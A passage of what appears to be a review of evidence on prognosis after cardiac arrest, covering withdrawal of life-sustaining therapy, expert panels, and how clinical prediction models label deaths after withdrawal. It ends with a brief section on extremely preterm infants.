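A poor outcome is likely if the patient has at least two of the six signs. "Poor" usually means death or dependence on others for basic daily activities. The rule requires two signs because one alone can be misleading. Sedatives can suppress reflexes and distort an EEG, burst red blood cells also release NSE, and electrical interference can spoil a reading of the evoked potentials.

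The rule dates from 2021. The 2025 version applies it to more patients and adds signs of likely recovery, such as a normal NSE level or a continuous EEG. Resuscitation Council UK has adopted the same rule. The American Heart Association's *Part 11*, its guideline on care after cardiac arrest, also calls for several tests, but starts the 72 hours once the patient is off sedation and back at normal temperature. For cooled patients, that usually means waiting at least five days.

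Three studies with 1,791 patients found no false positives for the 2021 rule, with a 95% confidence interval reaching up to 3.7%. In a survey of 640 healthcare providers, however, 51% would accept a false-positive rate of no more than 0.1% when withdrawing treatment from someone who might otherwise recover. Showing that the rule meets this standard would take more than 3,000 patients who recovered well, none of whom had shown two signs.

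The rule also left the prognosis indeterminate for almost half of the patients in the validation studies, and 21% of those patients recovered. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* estimates that the new favourable signs could reduce the indeterminate share to 20–30%. These signs matter most when the tests disagree. In one study of 2,245 patients, 104 had one unfavourable sign and at least one favourable sign, and 33 of those 104 (32%) had a good outcome six months later.

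### Withdrawal before 72 hours

Doctors often withdraw treatment before the 72 hours have passed. Nolan and colleagues cite a study of nine American hospitals in which the rate of early withdrawal for neurological reasons ranged from 20% to 60%, and was lower where doctors consulted neurologists more often. Earlier studies matched patients whose treatment was withdrawn early with others whose treatment continued. They suggest that a substantial proportion of the first group might have recovered well.

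One reason for the hurry is that the brainstem, which controls breathing, survives a lack of oxygen better than the rest of the brain. A patient may start to breathe unaided without ever regaining consciousness, and stopping the ventilator will then no longer cause death. Some doctors call the time before this happens the "window of opportunity for death". A family that fears permanent unconsciousness more than death may feel it has to decide before the window closes.

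The fear that patients will survive in a vegetative state is reasonable. In an Italian study, 61 of 195 survivors (31%) were in that state six months after the arrest, compared with 1 of 243 in a northern European study.

Waiting also gives patients time to wake up. In a Pittsburgh registry described in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), half of the withdrawals of life support for neurological reasons took place within 76 hours of the arrest. Patients who recovered woke after a median of 47 hours, but a quarter of them took more than 91 hours. In three other studies, the prevalence of waking more than 48 hours after sedation ended was 22% to 34%, and 73% to 90% of these late wakers had a good outcome. The last of them woke on day 23. Some late wakers were probably still clearing sedatives from their bodies, since late waking was more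 common in patients with kidney failure and in those who had received midazolam, a longer-acting drug.

### Matching withdrawn patients with Korean and Italian patients

The early studies left open whether WLST also causes avoidable deaths when doctors wait as the guidelines advise. *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined 497 patients from two international trials of temperature control. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from all of them more than 72 hours after the arrest (median 143 hours), at least partly because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The study drew its controls from 975 patients in a Korean registry and 245 in an Italian study, none of whom had undergone WLST.

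Lagebrant and colleagues gave each patient a propensity score for WLST, based on characteristics such as age, the time until the heart restarted and whether anyone had seen the collapse. They then paired patients whose life support was withdrawn with controls who had a similar score and the same number of unfavourable signs. They did this separately for Korea and Italy, first for patients with two or more signs and then for all patients. A good outcome meant independence in basic daily activities after six months.

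| | Two or more signs, Korea | Two or more signs, Italy | All patients, Korea | All patients, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn patients with a match | 133 of 303 (44%) | 69 of 303 (23%) | 298 of 496 (60%) | 166 of 497 (33%) |
| Good outcome, withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 1 (0.3%) | 0 |
| Good outcome, controls | 0 | 0 | 55 (18%) | 43 (26%) |
| Severely disabled survivors, withdrawn | 0 | 0 | 4 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
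| Severely disabled survivors, controls | 20 (15%) | 17 (25%) | 41 (14%) | 37 (22%) |

No patient with two or more signs recovered well in either group. More than half of the patients whose life support was withdrawn had no Korean match, and more than three-quarters had no Italian one. This would normally be a serious weakness, but it matters less here because none of the 413 Korean and Italian patients with two or more signs, matched or not, had a good outcome. With that many patients, the true rate of good recovery could still be as high as about 0.9%.

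One of the three validation studies of the two-sign rule also used the Korean registry, so this result comes partly from the same patients.

Continued treatment kept some of these patients alive with severe disability. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that, of the 303 patients with two or more signs whose life support was withdrawn, 69 (23%) would have survived with severe disability if it had continued. If a model counts death and severe disability together as a poor outcome, the label for these 69 is correct either way, but withdrawal still ended the lives of any who would have accepted living with severe disability.

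The comparison of all patients is less reassuring. The abstract reports good outcomes in 18% of Korean and 26% of Italian controls with an indeterminate prognosis, meaning no more than one unfavourable sign. But those percentages are based on all 298 Korean and 166 Italian controls, including 150 and 72 patients with two or more signs, none of whom recovered well. Among the remaining 148 Korean and 94 Italian controls, who had at most one recorded sign, the rates were about 37% and 46%.

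Lagebrant and colleagues also weighted the controls to resemble all the patients whose life support was withdrawn, including those without a match. They estimated that 17% to 18% of the whole withdrawal group would have had a good outcome if treatment had continued.

These estimates could be too high. A patient whose treatment stopped on day six was, by definition, still unconscious then. None of the matching characteristics shows whether the control was also still unconscious on day six, so the patient could be matched to a control who woke on day four. The number of signs reflects part of this difference but probably not all of it.

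Other flaws could make them too low. The withdrawn patients typically had results from four of the tests, while their Korean controls had results from only two. One bad result out of two is more worrying than one out of four, so some controls may have had worse injuries than the withdrawn patients they were matched with.

A broader comparison suggests a smaller effect. Lagebrant and colleagues also matched eligible patients from the trials with eligible patients from Korea and Italy, whether or not anyone had withdrawn treatment. In both groups, 31% to 32% recovered well. This does not rule out the estimate above, because 88 lost recoveries would be only about 3% of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, and differences in care between the trials and ordinary hospitals could easily hide a gap of that size.

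### German patients whose treatment continued for four weeks

Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, avoided matching. They enrolled patients at eight German hospitals who were off sedation and still comatose three days after the arrest. Of the 149 who met the main criteria, they excluded 39 who underwent WLST within four weeks and lost track of nine others. After a year, 33 of the remaining 101 had a good outcome, meaning no worse than moderate disability. Of the other 68, 43 had died.

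The table shows how many of the patients who recovered well had an unfavourable result on each test, using the latest result available at one week and at two weeks.

| False positives | Within 7 days | Within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Eye reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) |
| EEG | 2 of 19 (11%) | 0 of 20 |
| Evoked potentials | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 |
| NSE (90 micrograms per litre or more) | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 |

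Repeating the tests reduced false positives. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result from the two weeks instead of the last, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 18% for eye reflexes and from 0% to 10% for EEG. Some patients who looked hopeless in the first week no longer did in the second.

Combining the tests also improved prediction. Five of the 18 patients with exactly one unfavourable sign in the first week recovered well, compared with one of the 15 with two or more. That patient had absent eye reflexes and a highly malignant EEG, which seems to meet the European two-sign rule, but had no unfavourable signs by the second week. If doctors had withdrawn treatment in the first week, the false prediction of a poor outcome would have been recorded as correct.

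By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none of them recovered well. With so few patients, however, the true recovery rate could be as high as 21%.

A Korean study by Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, found a similar pattern in 130 patients at a hospital where doctors rarely withdraw treatment. Eye reflexes were absent in 6 of the 62 patients who recovered well (10%), but no combination of two or more signs gave a false positive. This is partly because Park and colleagues set their thresholds for NSE and CT at levels that produced no false positives in these same patients, so no combination that included either test could produce one.

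Goetze and colleagues also scored patients' behaviour with the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, which runs from 0 to 23 and covers responses such as tracking an object or obeying a command. The first score did not distinguish patients who would recover from those who would not. The best score within two weeks did, with a median of 17 in those who recovered well and 4 in the others. Adding this best score to age, eye reflexes, EEG and NSE raised the AUC from 0.89 to 0.93. If life support stops on day four, the patient's best score over the full two weeks cannot be measured.

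### The 39 patients left out

The 39 patients who underwent WLST were similar to the others on admission but had much worse test results over the next two weeks. Evoked potentials were absent in 48% of them, compared with 7% of the patients who had a poor outcome under continued treatment and none of those who recovered well. Goetze and colleagues applied their statistical model to the 30 WLST patients with complete data, and for 27 of them the predicted probability of a poor outcome was 90% or more. They argue that if doctors had often withdrawn life support from patients who could recover, the WLST group would have looked more like the patients who recovered.

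This argument is weaker than it seems, because the doctors and families knew the test results and would be expected to stop treatment more often for patients with bad ones. The comparison shows that decisions tended to follow the tests, but not whether the tests were right about those patients. The model does not settle this either, because it was trained on a group with few patients who had such bad results. Their low scores on the recovery scale are also hard to interpret, since half of those with a known date of death had died within 11 days of the arrest and had less time to improve.

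Excluding the 39 patients could therefore hide false positives. At two weeks, none of the 33 patients who recovered well had two or more signs. If two of the 39 had two signs but would have recovered well with continued treatment, the false-positive rate would be 2 out of 35, or 6%, instead of zero.

Treatment decisions could also have contributed to the deaths among the remaining 101 patients, as Goetze and colleagues acknowledge. They did not systematically record causes of death or later limits on treatment. For example, a doctor who had seen a bad EEG in the first week might have decided against treating pneumonia in the sixth.

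### Thirty-eight experts judge 1,431 deaths

Elmer and colleagues asked experts what would probably have happened to patients who died. Their registry included 2,391 patients who were unresponsive after resuscitation between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either left hospital unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The remaining 1,431 had an uncertain outcome. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues counted their outcomes as uncertain because doctors might have held back treatments such as dialysis.

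Thirty-eight specialists reviewed these cases in video meetings of three or four people. They saw the original brain scans and EEGs and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each then independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life-sustaining treatment had continued. They chose one of seven ranges, from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

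| Chance of recovery | At least one expert gave this chance or higher | All experts did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 913 (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

The 63.8% figure is the share of patients for whom the most optimistic of about three experts put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. It does not mean that almost two-thirds of these patients would have recovered, or that most experts thought they might. The median estimate was below 1%, and larger panels would have produced a higher figure even if expert opinion were the same. Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because an earlier survey had found that doctors and others involved in care considered it important, but the figure is much lower at thresholds of 5% and 10%.

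The experts' disagreement may be the more important result. In 686 cases (47.9%), some experts put the chance of recovery below 1% and others put it at 1% or above. A family could therefore have heard a different prognosis depending on which specialist was on duty, even with the same scans and test results.

The experts knew that the patients had died and how, which probably made them more pessimistic. They had also rarely learned in their own practice when a hopeless prognosis was wrong. Experts from the treating hospital gave lower estimates than outsiders, perhaps because they knew the patients' circumstances better or shared the views that led to the withdrawals.

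Elmer and colleagues tested the panel by including 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts did well, and the lowest chance of recovery they gave any of these patients was 25% to 50%. But they saw information from the whole hospital stay, and patients who recover tend to look better long before they go home. The test shows that experts can recognize a promising patient, but not whether patients given a 2% chance would have recovered 2% of the time. Testing that would require continuing treatment for those patients.

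### How the three kinds of evidence fit together

For patients with at least two unfavourable signs, the Korean and Italian outcomes are the strongest evidence, and they suggest that WLST prevents very few good recoveries. The German study is consistent with this, but one of its 15 patients with two signs in the first week recovered well, which is a reason for caution about timing. Elmer and colleagues did not sort their cases by the two-sign rule, so their panel's results cannot be used to test it.

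Most of the uncertainty concerns patients without two recorded signs, who made up 194 (39%) of the 497 patients who had WLST in the study by Lagebrant and colleagues. The two-sign rule did not yet exist when they were treated, and some of their doctors may have had good reasons for WLST that were unrelated to the brain. Nolan and colleagues advise keeping the prognosis separate from the decision about treatment, which should also take account of age, other illnesses and the patient's wishes. WLST can be justified when the neurological prognosis is uncertain or even good.

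The sources differ on how many recoveries WLST prevents. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 17% to 18% of withdrawn patients would have recovered. For the panel, a rough ceiling is the top of the range chosen by the most optimistic expert for each patient. By that measure, 518 patients had a 1% chance of recovery, 470 had a 5% chance and 240 had a 10% chance. Even if the other 203 had been certain to recover, expected recoveries would total 256 of 1,431, or 18%. If they had a 25% chance instead, the figure would be 7%.

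The panel was therefore considerably more pessimistic, even though its looser definition of recovery included conscious patients who depended on others. Part of the gap arises because the panel's cases included people dying of organ failure, often within a day of the arrest, while Lagebrant and colleagues studied people who had survived for more than three days. The rest could be because the experts underestimated recovery, or because the Korean and Italian controls were healthier than the matching could detect. Both probably contribute, but the available data don't show how much each does.

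Researchers training a prognostic model need to label deaths after WLST according to the evidence for a poor prognosis. If a patient had two or more unfavourable signs after 72 hours and off sedation, "poor outcome" is probably the right label, and it is more certain if the signs persisted into the second week. The label is indeterminate for patients who had one sign or none, and for many who died before doctors could complete the tests. Elmer and colleagues cite research suggesting that most American patients die before a reliable prognosis is possible. Expert estimates are one way to supply the missing labels, and researchers have begun to train models on them.

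## Cardiac arrest: prediction models trained on different labels

*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2023) reviews research on machine learning and bias. It identifies four ways a model can create a self-fulfilling prophecy or worsen an existing one.

First, a model can reproduce doctors' mistaken beliefs if its training ignores treatment decisions, which is common because databases leave out much of what doctors do. Second, doctors' pessimism and a model's pessimistic predictions can reinforce each other. Third, a model can make a new mistake, and its wrong prediction can come true because people act on it. Finally, a decision that was right at the time can become a self-fulfilling prophecy as medicine improves. Suppose nobody with a certain injury used to recover, but a new treatment could now save some of these patients. A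 model trained on the old records would still predict death, and doctors who trusted the prediction would stop care before the new treatment had time to work. Better labels would not prevent this, because the old labels were correct.

Cardiac arrest researchers have mostly studied how doctors' beliefs affect models' predictions. They train several models on the same patients, change only how they handle deaths after withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST), and compare the predictions.

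### Counting withdrawal as failure or as missing information

Elmer, Kurz and colleagues (2023), in *Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest*, studied 1,254 comatose patients at hospitals in Pittsburgh and Birmingham, Alabama, of whom 29% woke. They built two models from examinations, laboratory results, scans and EEGs available early after arrival. They used logistic regression to predict whether a patient would wake, counting everyone who died after WLST for neurological reasons as not waking. They used Cox regression to predict the time to awakening, censoring these patients at withdrawal.

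Censoring a patient means using the record up to a certain moment and treating everything after it as unknown. A Cox model gives each patient a rate of awakening at time t:

h(t | X) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline rate shared by all patients, and each coefficient β describes how much one characteristic raises or lowers it. To estimate the coefficients, the algorithm compares, at each awakening, the patient who woke with everyone still comatose and under treatment. A patient whose treatment stopped on day four is included in these comparisons only through day four. This patient therefore counts as not having woken by then, but not as someone who would never have woken.

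Elmer and colleagues put the two models' predictions on a common scale and used another model to estimate each patient's probability of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST). For patients at higher risk of WLST, the logistic predictions were systematically more pessimistic than the Cox predictions. A difference in this direction was almost inevitable because the logistic model's labels counted withdrawal as failure. The comparison shows which patients the choice of label affects most, but it can't establish which model was closer to the truth.

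The Cox model's AUC averaged 0.93 in Pittsburgh and was 0.83 in Birmingham. We cannot use either figure to check what the model implies about patients after their treatment stopped.

Censoring patients when treatment is withdrawn gives the right answer only if withdrawal carries no information about prognosis beyond the patients' recorded characteristics. Among patients with the same characteristics who are still comatose on a given day, those whose treatment stops must have had the same chance of waking later, if treatment had continued, as those whose treatment does continue.

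Suppose that 100 patients look identical in the database and 20 of them wake within three days. Doctors then stop treatment for 40 of the other 80, and 10 of the 40 whose treatment continues wake later. Counting withdrawals as failures gives an awakening rate of 30%. Censoring applies the later rate of 10 in 40 to all 80, which adds 20 awakenings to the first 20 and gives 40%. That is correct if the withdrawn patients had the same chance of waking as those whose treatment continued, but if the doctors correctly picked out 40 patients who would never wake, the true rate is 30% and censoring overestimates it.

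The condition is unlikely to hold in this study. The models used information from soon after arrival, while doctors who withdrew treatment days later had also seen the patient's progress and later test results. If this extra information helped doctors recognize some of the hopeless cases, the Cox model was probably too optimistic about the patients whose treatment was withdrawn. The logistic model was too pessimistic if any of those patients could have woken.

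### Ten ways to label the same deaths

Schoeffer and colleagues use the term "label indeterminacy" for situations where some labels are unknowable and can only be filled in with arbitrary choices or unverifiable assumptions. To measure its effect, they trained ten random forests (models that average the predictions of many decision trees) on records from one hospital. All ten learned from the 1,026 patients whose outcomes were known. They differed in how they handled the 1,650 patients who died after WLST.

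The simplest choice is to drop patients whose treatment was withdrawn, which leaves an unrepresentative group. Inverse probability weighting is meant to correct for this, but Schoeffer and colleagues report that their data violate both of its conditions. Some patients had signs so bad that doctors almost never continued treatment, and doctors also acted on information missing from the database, such as what families told them.

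Another choice is to assume that WLST was always right and label every patient who underwent it as someone who would not have recovered. This is very common in medical research, and it at least keeps these patients in the data. But it makes little sense to train a model as if doctors' decisions were perfect if its purpose is to improve on them.

Another method is to copy labels from similar patients. For each patient withdrawn from life support, Schoeffer and colleagues used the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome was known. This works only if a similar enough patient exists and the measure of similarity reflects what matters for recovery. The labels are also erratic, because each one depends on a single other patient and puts the chance of recovery at either 0% or 100%.

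The other six models used estimates from Elmer and colleagues' expert panel, which gave three estimates for each of 1,428 patients. Some used every estimate, while others used the average, the highest, or only estimates on which the experts broadly agreed.

| Treatment of WLST deaths in training | AUC, known outcomes | WLST patients given a 1% chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.925 | 30.1% |
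| Drop them and reweight the rest | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assume that none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copy the outcome of the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Use all three expert estimates | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Use the average expert estimate | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Use the highest expert estimate | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Use experts only if all are above 1% or all at or below it | 0.926 | 10.9% |
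| Use experts only if all are at or below 1% | 0.924 | 43.9% |
| The same, with reweighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The AUCs differ by less than 0.007, which is smaller than the variation between test samples for any single model. This is unsurprising because all ten models were trained on patients with known outcomes, and the AUC is calculated only on other patients with known outcomes.

The choice of label greatly changed the predictions for patients who had life support withdrawn (WLST). Schoeffer and colleagues used a threshold of 1%, which they describe as common in decisions about life support. The model whose labels treated WLST as correct put about 860 of the 1,650 patients at or below that threshold, while the model whose labels came from the most optimistic expert put about 10 there.

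The figure of 10 exaggerates the experts' optimism. In the panel's data, all the experts gave a chance of 1% or less to 518 patients, more than a third of those they reviewed. The model trained on the highest estimates still predicted a chance above 1% for almost everyone, probably for two reasons. Schoeffer and colleagues replaced each range with its upper end, so an estimate of "above 0% and up to 1%" became exactly 1%. A random forest also averages over similar patients. If 19 similar patients have a label of 0% and one has a label of 25%, the average is 1.25%, which is above the threshold. The models that used the experts' estimates only when all of them were 1% or less avoided most of this effect by leaving out the higher estimates. Their results were much closer to those of the model trained on the assumption that WLST was right.

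The models' predictions also differed for individual patients. For 323 patients whose life support was withdrawn (19.6%), at least one model predicted a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the model trained on the highest expert estimates predicted a chance of over 70%, while the model trained on outcomes copied from similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the second of these models gave the higher chance.

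The models ranked the patients in different orders, and 74 patients were in the bottom third of one model's ranking and the top third of another's. Making a model's predictions more or less optimistic overall would not remove such differences, because it would not change the order. Nobody knows which overall level would be right, either.

The 19.6% figure depends on which models the researchers included, because adding another can only increase it. Copying outcomes from similar patients contributed a great deal. For 202 patients, the model trained this way predicted a chance above 10%, while the model trained on the assumption that WLST was right predicted 1% or less. Two more common choices disagreed less often. For 111 patients (6.7%), the model trained on the assumption that WLST was right predicted 1% or less, while the model trained without patients who had WLST predicted more than 10%.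 Even so, the prognosis of many patients at one hospital would depend on a routine decision about data preparation.

Schoeffer and colleagues describe all the patients with indeterminate labels as WLST cases, but the group may be more mixed, because more than a third of the deaths the panel reviewed were from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. For someone dying of organ failure, it is less clear what continued treatment would have involved or whether it was possible.

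Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they constructed their labels, why they chose that method, which assumptions they could verify and which choices were arbitrary. They also recommend testing models on patients whose outcomes are known and comparing the models' predictions for patients whose outcomes are unknown, though this comparison can only reveal disagreements, not show which model is right.

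They argue that there may be no principled way to choose between the labels. This seems right for data from a single hospital that practises WLST. But researchers could run all ten models on patients in a place where doctors rarely withdraw treatment, such as the Korean hospitals that supplied controls for Lagebrant and colleagues, and check which models' predicted probabilities match how often patients recover. This test would not show what would have happened to a particular patient in Pittsburgh, but it could give researchers a reason to prefer one labelling method if care in the two places was similar enough.

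### Balancing known outcomes against expert estimates

Shen and colleagues kept the two kinds of information separate instead of converting everything into one kind of label. Their data included 1,068 patients with known outcomes, of whom 726 (68%) recovered, and 1,429 patients with only the same panel's estimates. They trained a neural network to make a two-part loss as small as possible. A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit its training data:

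L = L_known + λ × L_experts

L_known is the weighted average of a penalty over the patients with known outcomes. Each patient's penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the outcome that occurred. For a patient who recovered, the penalty is 0.11 if the model predicted a 90% chance of recovery and 2.30 if it predicted 10%. A setting, ω, multiplies the penalty for patients who did not recover.

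L_experts is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the mean expert estimate, taken over the patients who have expert estimates. The setting λ controls the weight of this term, and at λ = 0 the expert estimates have no effect on the model.

Shen and colleagues tried 42 combinations of ω and λ. They also trained other kinds of model, including XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

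| Model | AUC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average distance from expert estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, experts ignored (ω = 1, λ = 0) | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Neural network, moderate alignment (ω = 8, λ = 0.5) | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Neural network, strong alignment (ω = 32, λ = 4) | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |
| XGBoost, experts ignored | 0.871 | 0.120 | 0.405 |
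| XGBoost, trained on average expert estimates | 0.878 | 0.173 | 0.164 |
| XGBoost, all uncertain patients labelled 0 | 0.873 | 0.193 | 0.140 |

The three neural networks have almost the same AUC, but the two aligned with the experts gave much less accurate probabilities for patients with known outcomes. A model that gave all of those patients a 68% chance of recovery would have a Brier score of 0.218. Both aligned networks had worse scores, although they still ranked patients well.

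Much of this damage probably comes from ω rather than the expert estimates. With ω = 32, the 342 patients who did not recover count as 10,944, so the network is trained as if about 6% of the known group had recovered instead of 68%. The strongly aligned network combines this weight with a high λ, so its results do not show the effect of the expert estimates alone.

The network trained without the experts' estimates has the opposite problem. Its predictions for the uncertain patients differed from the experts' estimates by an average of 41 percentage points, mostly because they were higher. That would imply roughly two in five of these patients could have recovered. Lagebrant and colleagues estimated 17% to 18% for patients whose life support was withdrawn, and those patients had already survived the dangerous first three days. The network was trained on a group in which most patients recovered,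 and then applied to patients who were much sicker on arrival. About two-thirds of the uncertain patients had lost brainstem reflexes, compared with 9% of those who recovered.

The trade-off arises because a model gives the same prediction to any two patients with the same recorded characteristics, and Shen and colleagues deliberately used only nine. Suppose ten patients are identical in all nine. Treatment continued for four of them, and two (50%) recovered. The other six died after withdrawal, and the experts gave them an average 5% chance of recovery. The model has to give all ten patients the same prediction, which can't be close to both 50% and 5%.

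One explanation for such a gap is that the six patients were in worse condition in ways that the nine characteristics miss. The experts saw brain scans and EEGs, so they could have recognized this. If so, giving the model the same information should reduce the conflict. The other explanation is that the experts were too pessimistic, in which case more information about the patients would not remove the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest adding continuous EEG in future work, which would help separate the two explanations.

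### Why agreement with experts is not accuracy

The XGBoost results are a reason for caution in judging a model by its distance from expert estimates. The model trained on the experts' own averages had an average distance of 0.164, while the model trained as if none of the uncertain patients could have recovered was closer to the experts, at 0.140. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern with random forests (0.169 against 0.147) and with TabPFN, a neural network for tables of data (0.162 against 0.128).

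The likely reason is that most expert estimates were close to zero, while similar patients who had recovered pulled the models' predictions upward. Any label that lowers the predictions reduces the average distance, even if it contradicts the experts about particular patients. A model can therefore score well by predicting a low chance of recovery for everyone. Strong alignment similarly lowered the network's predictions towards 1% for the 225 patients to whom every expert had given a higher chance, along with the rest.

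Even a model that reproduced the panel's judgments perfectly would be only as accurate as the panel, and its predictions would include any mistaken pessimism the experts share. A family might then take the model's prediction as independent support for the doctor's view when it only repeated that view.

Averaging the estimates can also hide disagreement about how to interpret the evidence. If two experts see no chance of recovery and a third gives 25%, the average is about 8%, which none of them believes. How researchers convert ranges into numbers matters less. When Shen and colleagues used the lower end or the middle of each range instead of the upper end, the strongly aligned network's distance stayed between 0.045 and 0.053, and the comparison with the network that ignored experts did not change.

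Shen and colleagues accept that better agreement does not mean that a model's predicted probabilities are the true ones. They present their method as a way to show the trade-off and do not recommend a single best setting.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest designing models to predict something researchers can check, such as how experts judged similar cases or whether they agreed. A doctor would then receive an estimate of what a panel would think, openly presented as opinion. This is a more honest use of the panel's work, but it depends on users remembering that the estimate is an opinion, and they could easily take "experts would give this patient 1%" to mean "this patient has a 1% chance".

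### How EEG models label deaths after withdrawal

Expert estimates of this kind are very rare. Most researchers who train models on EEGs have only the outcomes hospitals recorded, and many use the public I-CARE database. *The International Cardiac Arrest Research (I-CARE) Consortium Electroencephalography Database*, by Amorim, Zheng and colleagues, describes its 1,020 comatose patients from seven hospitals in the United States, the Netherlands and Belgium.

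I-CARE uses the Cerebral Performance Category (CPC), which runs from 1 (good function) to 5 (death). A CPC of 1 or 2 counts as a good outcome and 3 to 5 as a poor one. The database contains 369 good outcomes and 651 poor ones, and 603 of the poor outcomes (93%) are deaths. A model trained on these data to predict a poor outcome therefore mostly learns to predict death.

The public files do not record whether a death followed withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment. *I-CARE* (Amorim, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) lists clinical fields for age, sex, hospital, details of the arrest, temperature treatment and outcome, but none for treatment limitation or cause of death. It also cites estimates that 50% to 80% of comatose intensive care patients have treatment withdrawn because of a poor neurological prognosis. Researchers cannot identify these patients in the public files, so they cannot censor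 them, drop them or give them expert labels.

Amorim and colleagues write in their account of the database that the available data cannot be used to determine how likely bias from self-fulfilling prophecies is, particularly because the treating doctors could see the EEGs. The hospitals followed international guidelines on prognosis, which should have prevented some hasty decisions. But a doctor following those guidelines could still have used an EEG pattern as a reason to stop treatment.

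Treatment decisions can also affect the EEG recording. Monitoring may end when treatment is withdrawn, and doctors who expect a poor outcome may treat seizures less intensively, which changes the later EEG. A model that analyzes the whole recording could detect these effects as well as signs of brain injury. Amorim and colleagues warn that differences in recording length may limit the use of models trained on the data over time.

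In 2023, teams in a public competition used the database to predict patients' recovery. The organizers released the data of 607 patients and kept the rest for testing. One entry, *Multimodal deep learning approach to predicting neurological recovery from coma* (2024), combines EEGs with clinical data. Its introduction mentions the risk of self-fulfilling predictions, but the task was still to classify outcomes as "good" or "poor".

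Later models kept these labels. *Biaxialformer* (2025), a neural network for EEGs, counts both death and severe disability as poor outcomes. *NeuroECG* (2026) uses the same division into good and poor outcomes for heart recordings from 412 I-CARE patients. Its final classifier gives each good outcome 1.7 times the weight of a poor one, which compensates for the smaller number of good outcomes. The weighting does not account for patients who had a poor outcome but might have had a good one if treatment had continued.

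*A principal component entropy metric for assessing global synchronicity in EEG signals* compares 47 patients who had a CPC of 1 with 112 who died. Leaving out everyone in between makes the EEG comparison cleaner, but the "bad outcome" group then consists entirely of deaths, any of which might have followed WLST.

Studies outside I-CARE show that it is hard to keep a test separate from the treatment decision. In *The effect of sedation and time after cardiac arrest on coma outcome*, doctors did not see the results of the computer analysis under study, but they could count an EEG that did not react to stimulation as one of at least two signs needed to consider withdrawing life-sustaining treatment. Hiding the computer's results therefore only partly separated the test from the decision, because doctors could still use information from the patient's EEG.

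The Dutch hospitals in *Outcome Prediction of Postanoxic Coma* decided whether to withdraw treatment based on evoked potentials, movement and brainstem reflexes, and normally waited at least 72 hours. They did not use the EEG for this decision, which makes a direct self-fulfilling prophecy less likely. An indirect one is still possible. If the evoked potentials wrongly indicated a poor outcome and doctors withdrew treatment, the patient's death would make a bad EEG look like a correct prediction.

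An EEG model can treat withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy (WLST) separately from other poor outcomes. *Neurological Prognostication of Post-Cardiac-Arrest Coma Patients Using EEG Data* (Shen, Elmer and Chen, 2023) used records of 922 patients to model awakening, WLST and death from other causes as three events. Its classifier estimates a patient's chance of waking if nobody withdraws treatment. The model was no less accurate than simpler versions that did not separate the events. This approach requires a database that records which deaths followed WLST.

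Researchers may be able to recover that information from hospital records. In *Large-scale automated phenotyping of cardiac arrest and withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Clive, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained models on records from two large hospitals to identify patients who died after WLST. The models achieved an AUC of 0.992 on held-out patients. Nearly half of the comatose patients had died after WLST, 42% of them within 72 hours. If a similar proportion of I-CARE patients died after WLST, close to 500 of the dataset's 603 deaths would have indeterminate labels.

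The method did not transfer reliably between the two hospitals. The number of WLST deaths a model found at one hospital depended on where Clive and colleagues had trained it, so researchers would need to check its results by hand at each new hospital before using them to correct a database.

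## Extremely preterm birth: hospital policy inside survival estimates

Gestational age is the length of a pregnancy, counted in weeks from the first day of the mother's last period. Most babies are born at about 40 weeks, and a birth before 28 weeks is extremely preterm. At 22 to 24 weeks, a baby's lungs are too immature to work without help. Parents and doctors have to choose between active treatment, such as a breathing tube, and comfort care, which keeps the baby warm and free from pain without trying to prolong life.

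For extremely preterm infants, the main decision is whether to start treatment, whereas in brain injury and cardiac arrest doctors mostly decide whether to stop it. The decision's effect on survival records is easier to measure in preterm infants because those this immature almost never survive untreated.

Rysavy, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants*, studied 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks at 24 American hospitals. They counted an infant as actively treated if doctors tried any potentially lifesaving measure after birth, from chest compressions to intravenous nutrition. All the untreated infants died within 24 hours. The table gives survival to 18–22 months after the due date.

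| Gestational age | Actively treated | Survival, all infants | Survival, treated infants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weeks | 22.1% | 5.1% | 23.1% |
| 23 weeks | 71.8% | 23.6% | 33.3% |
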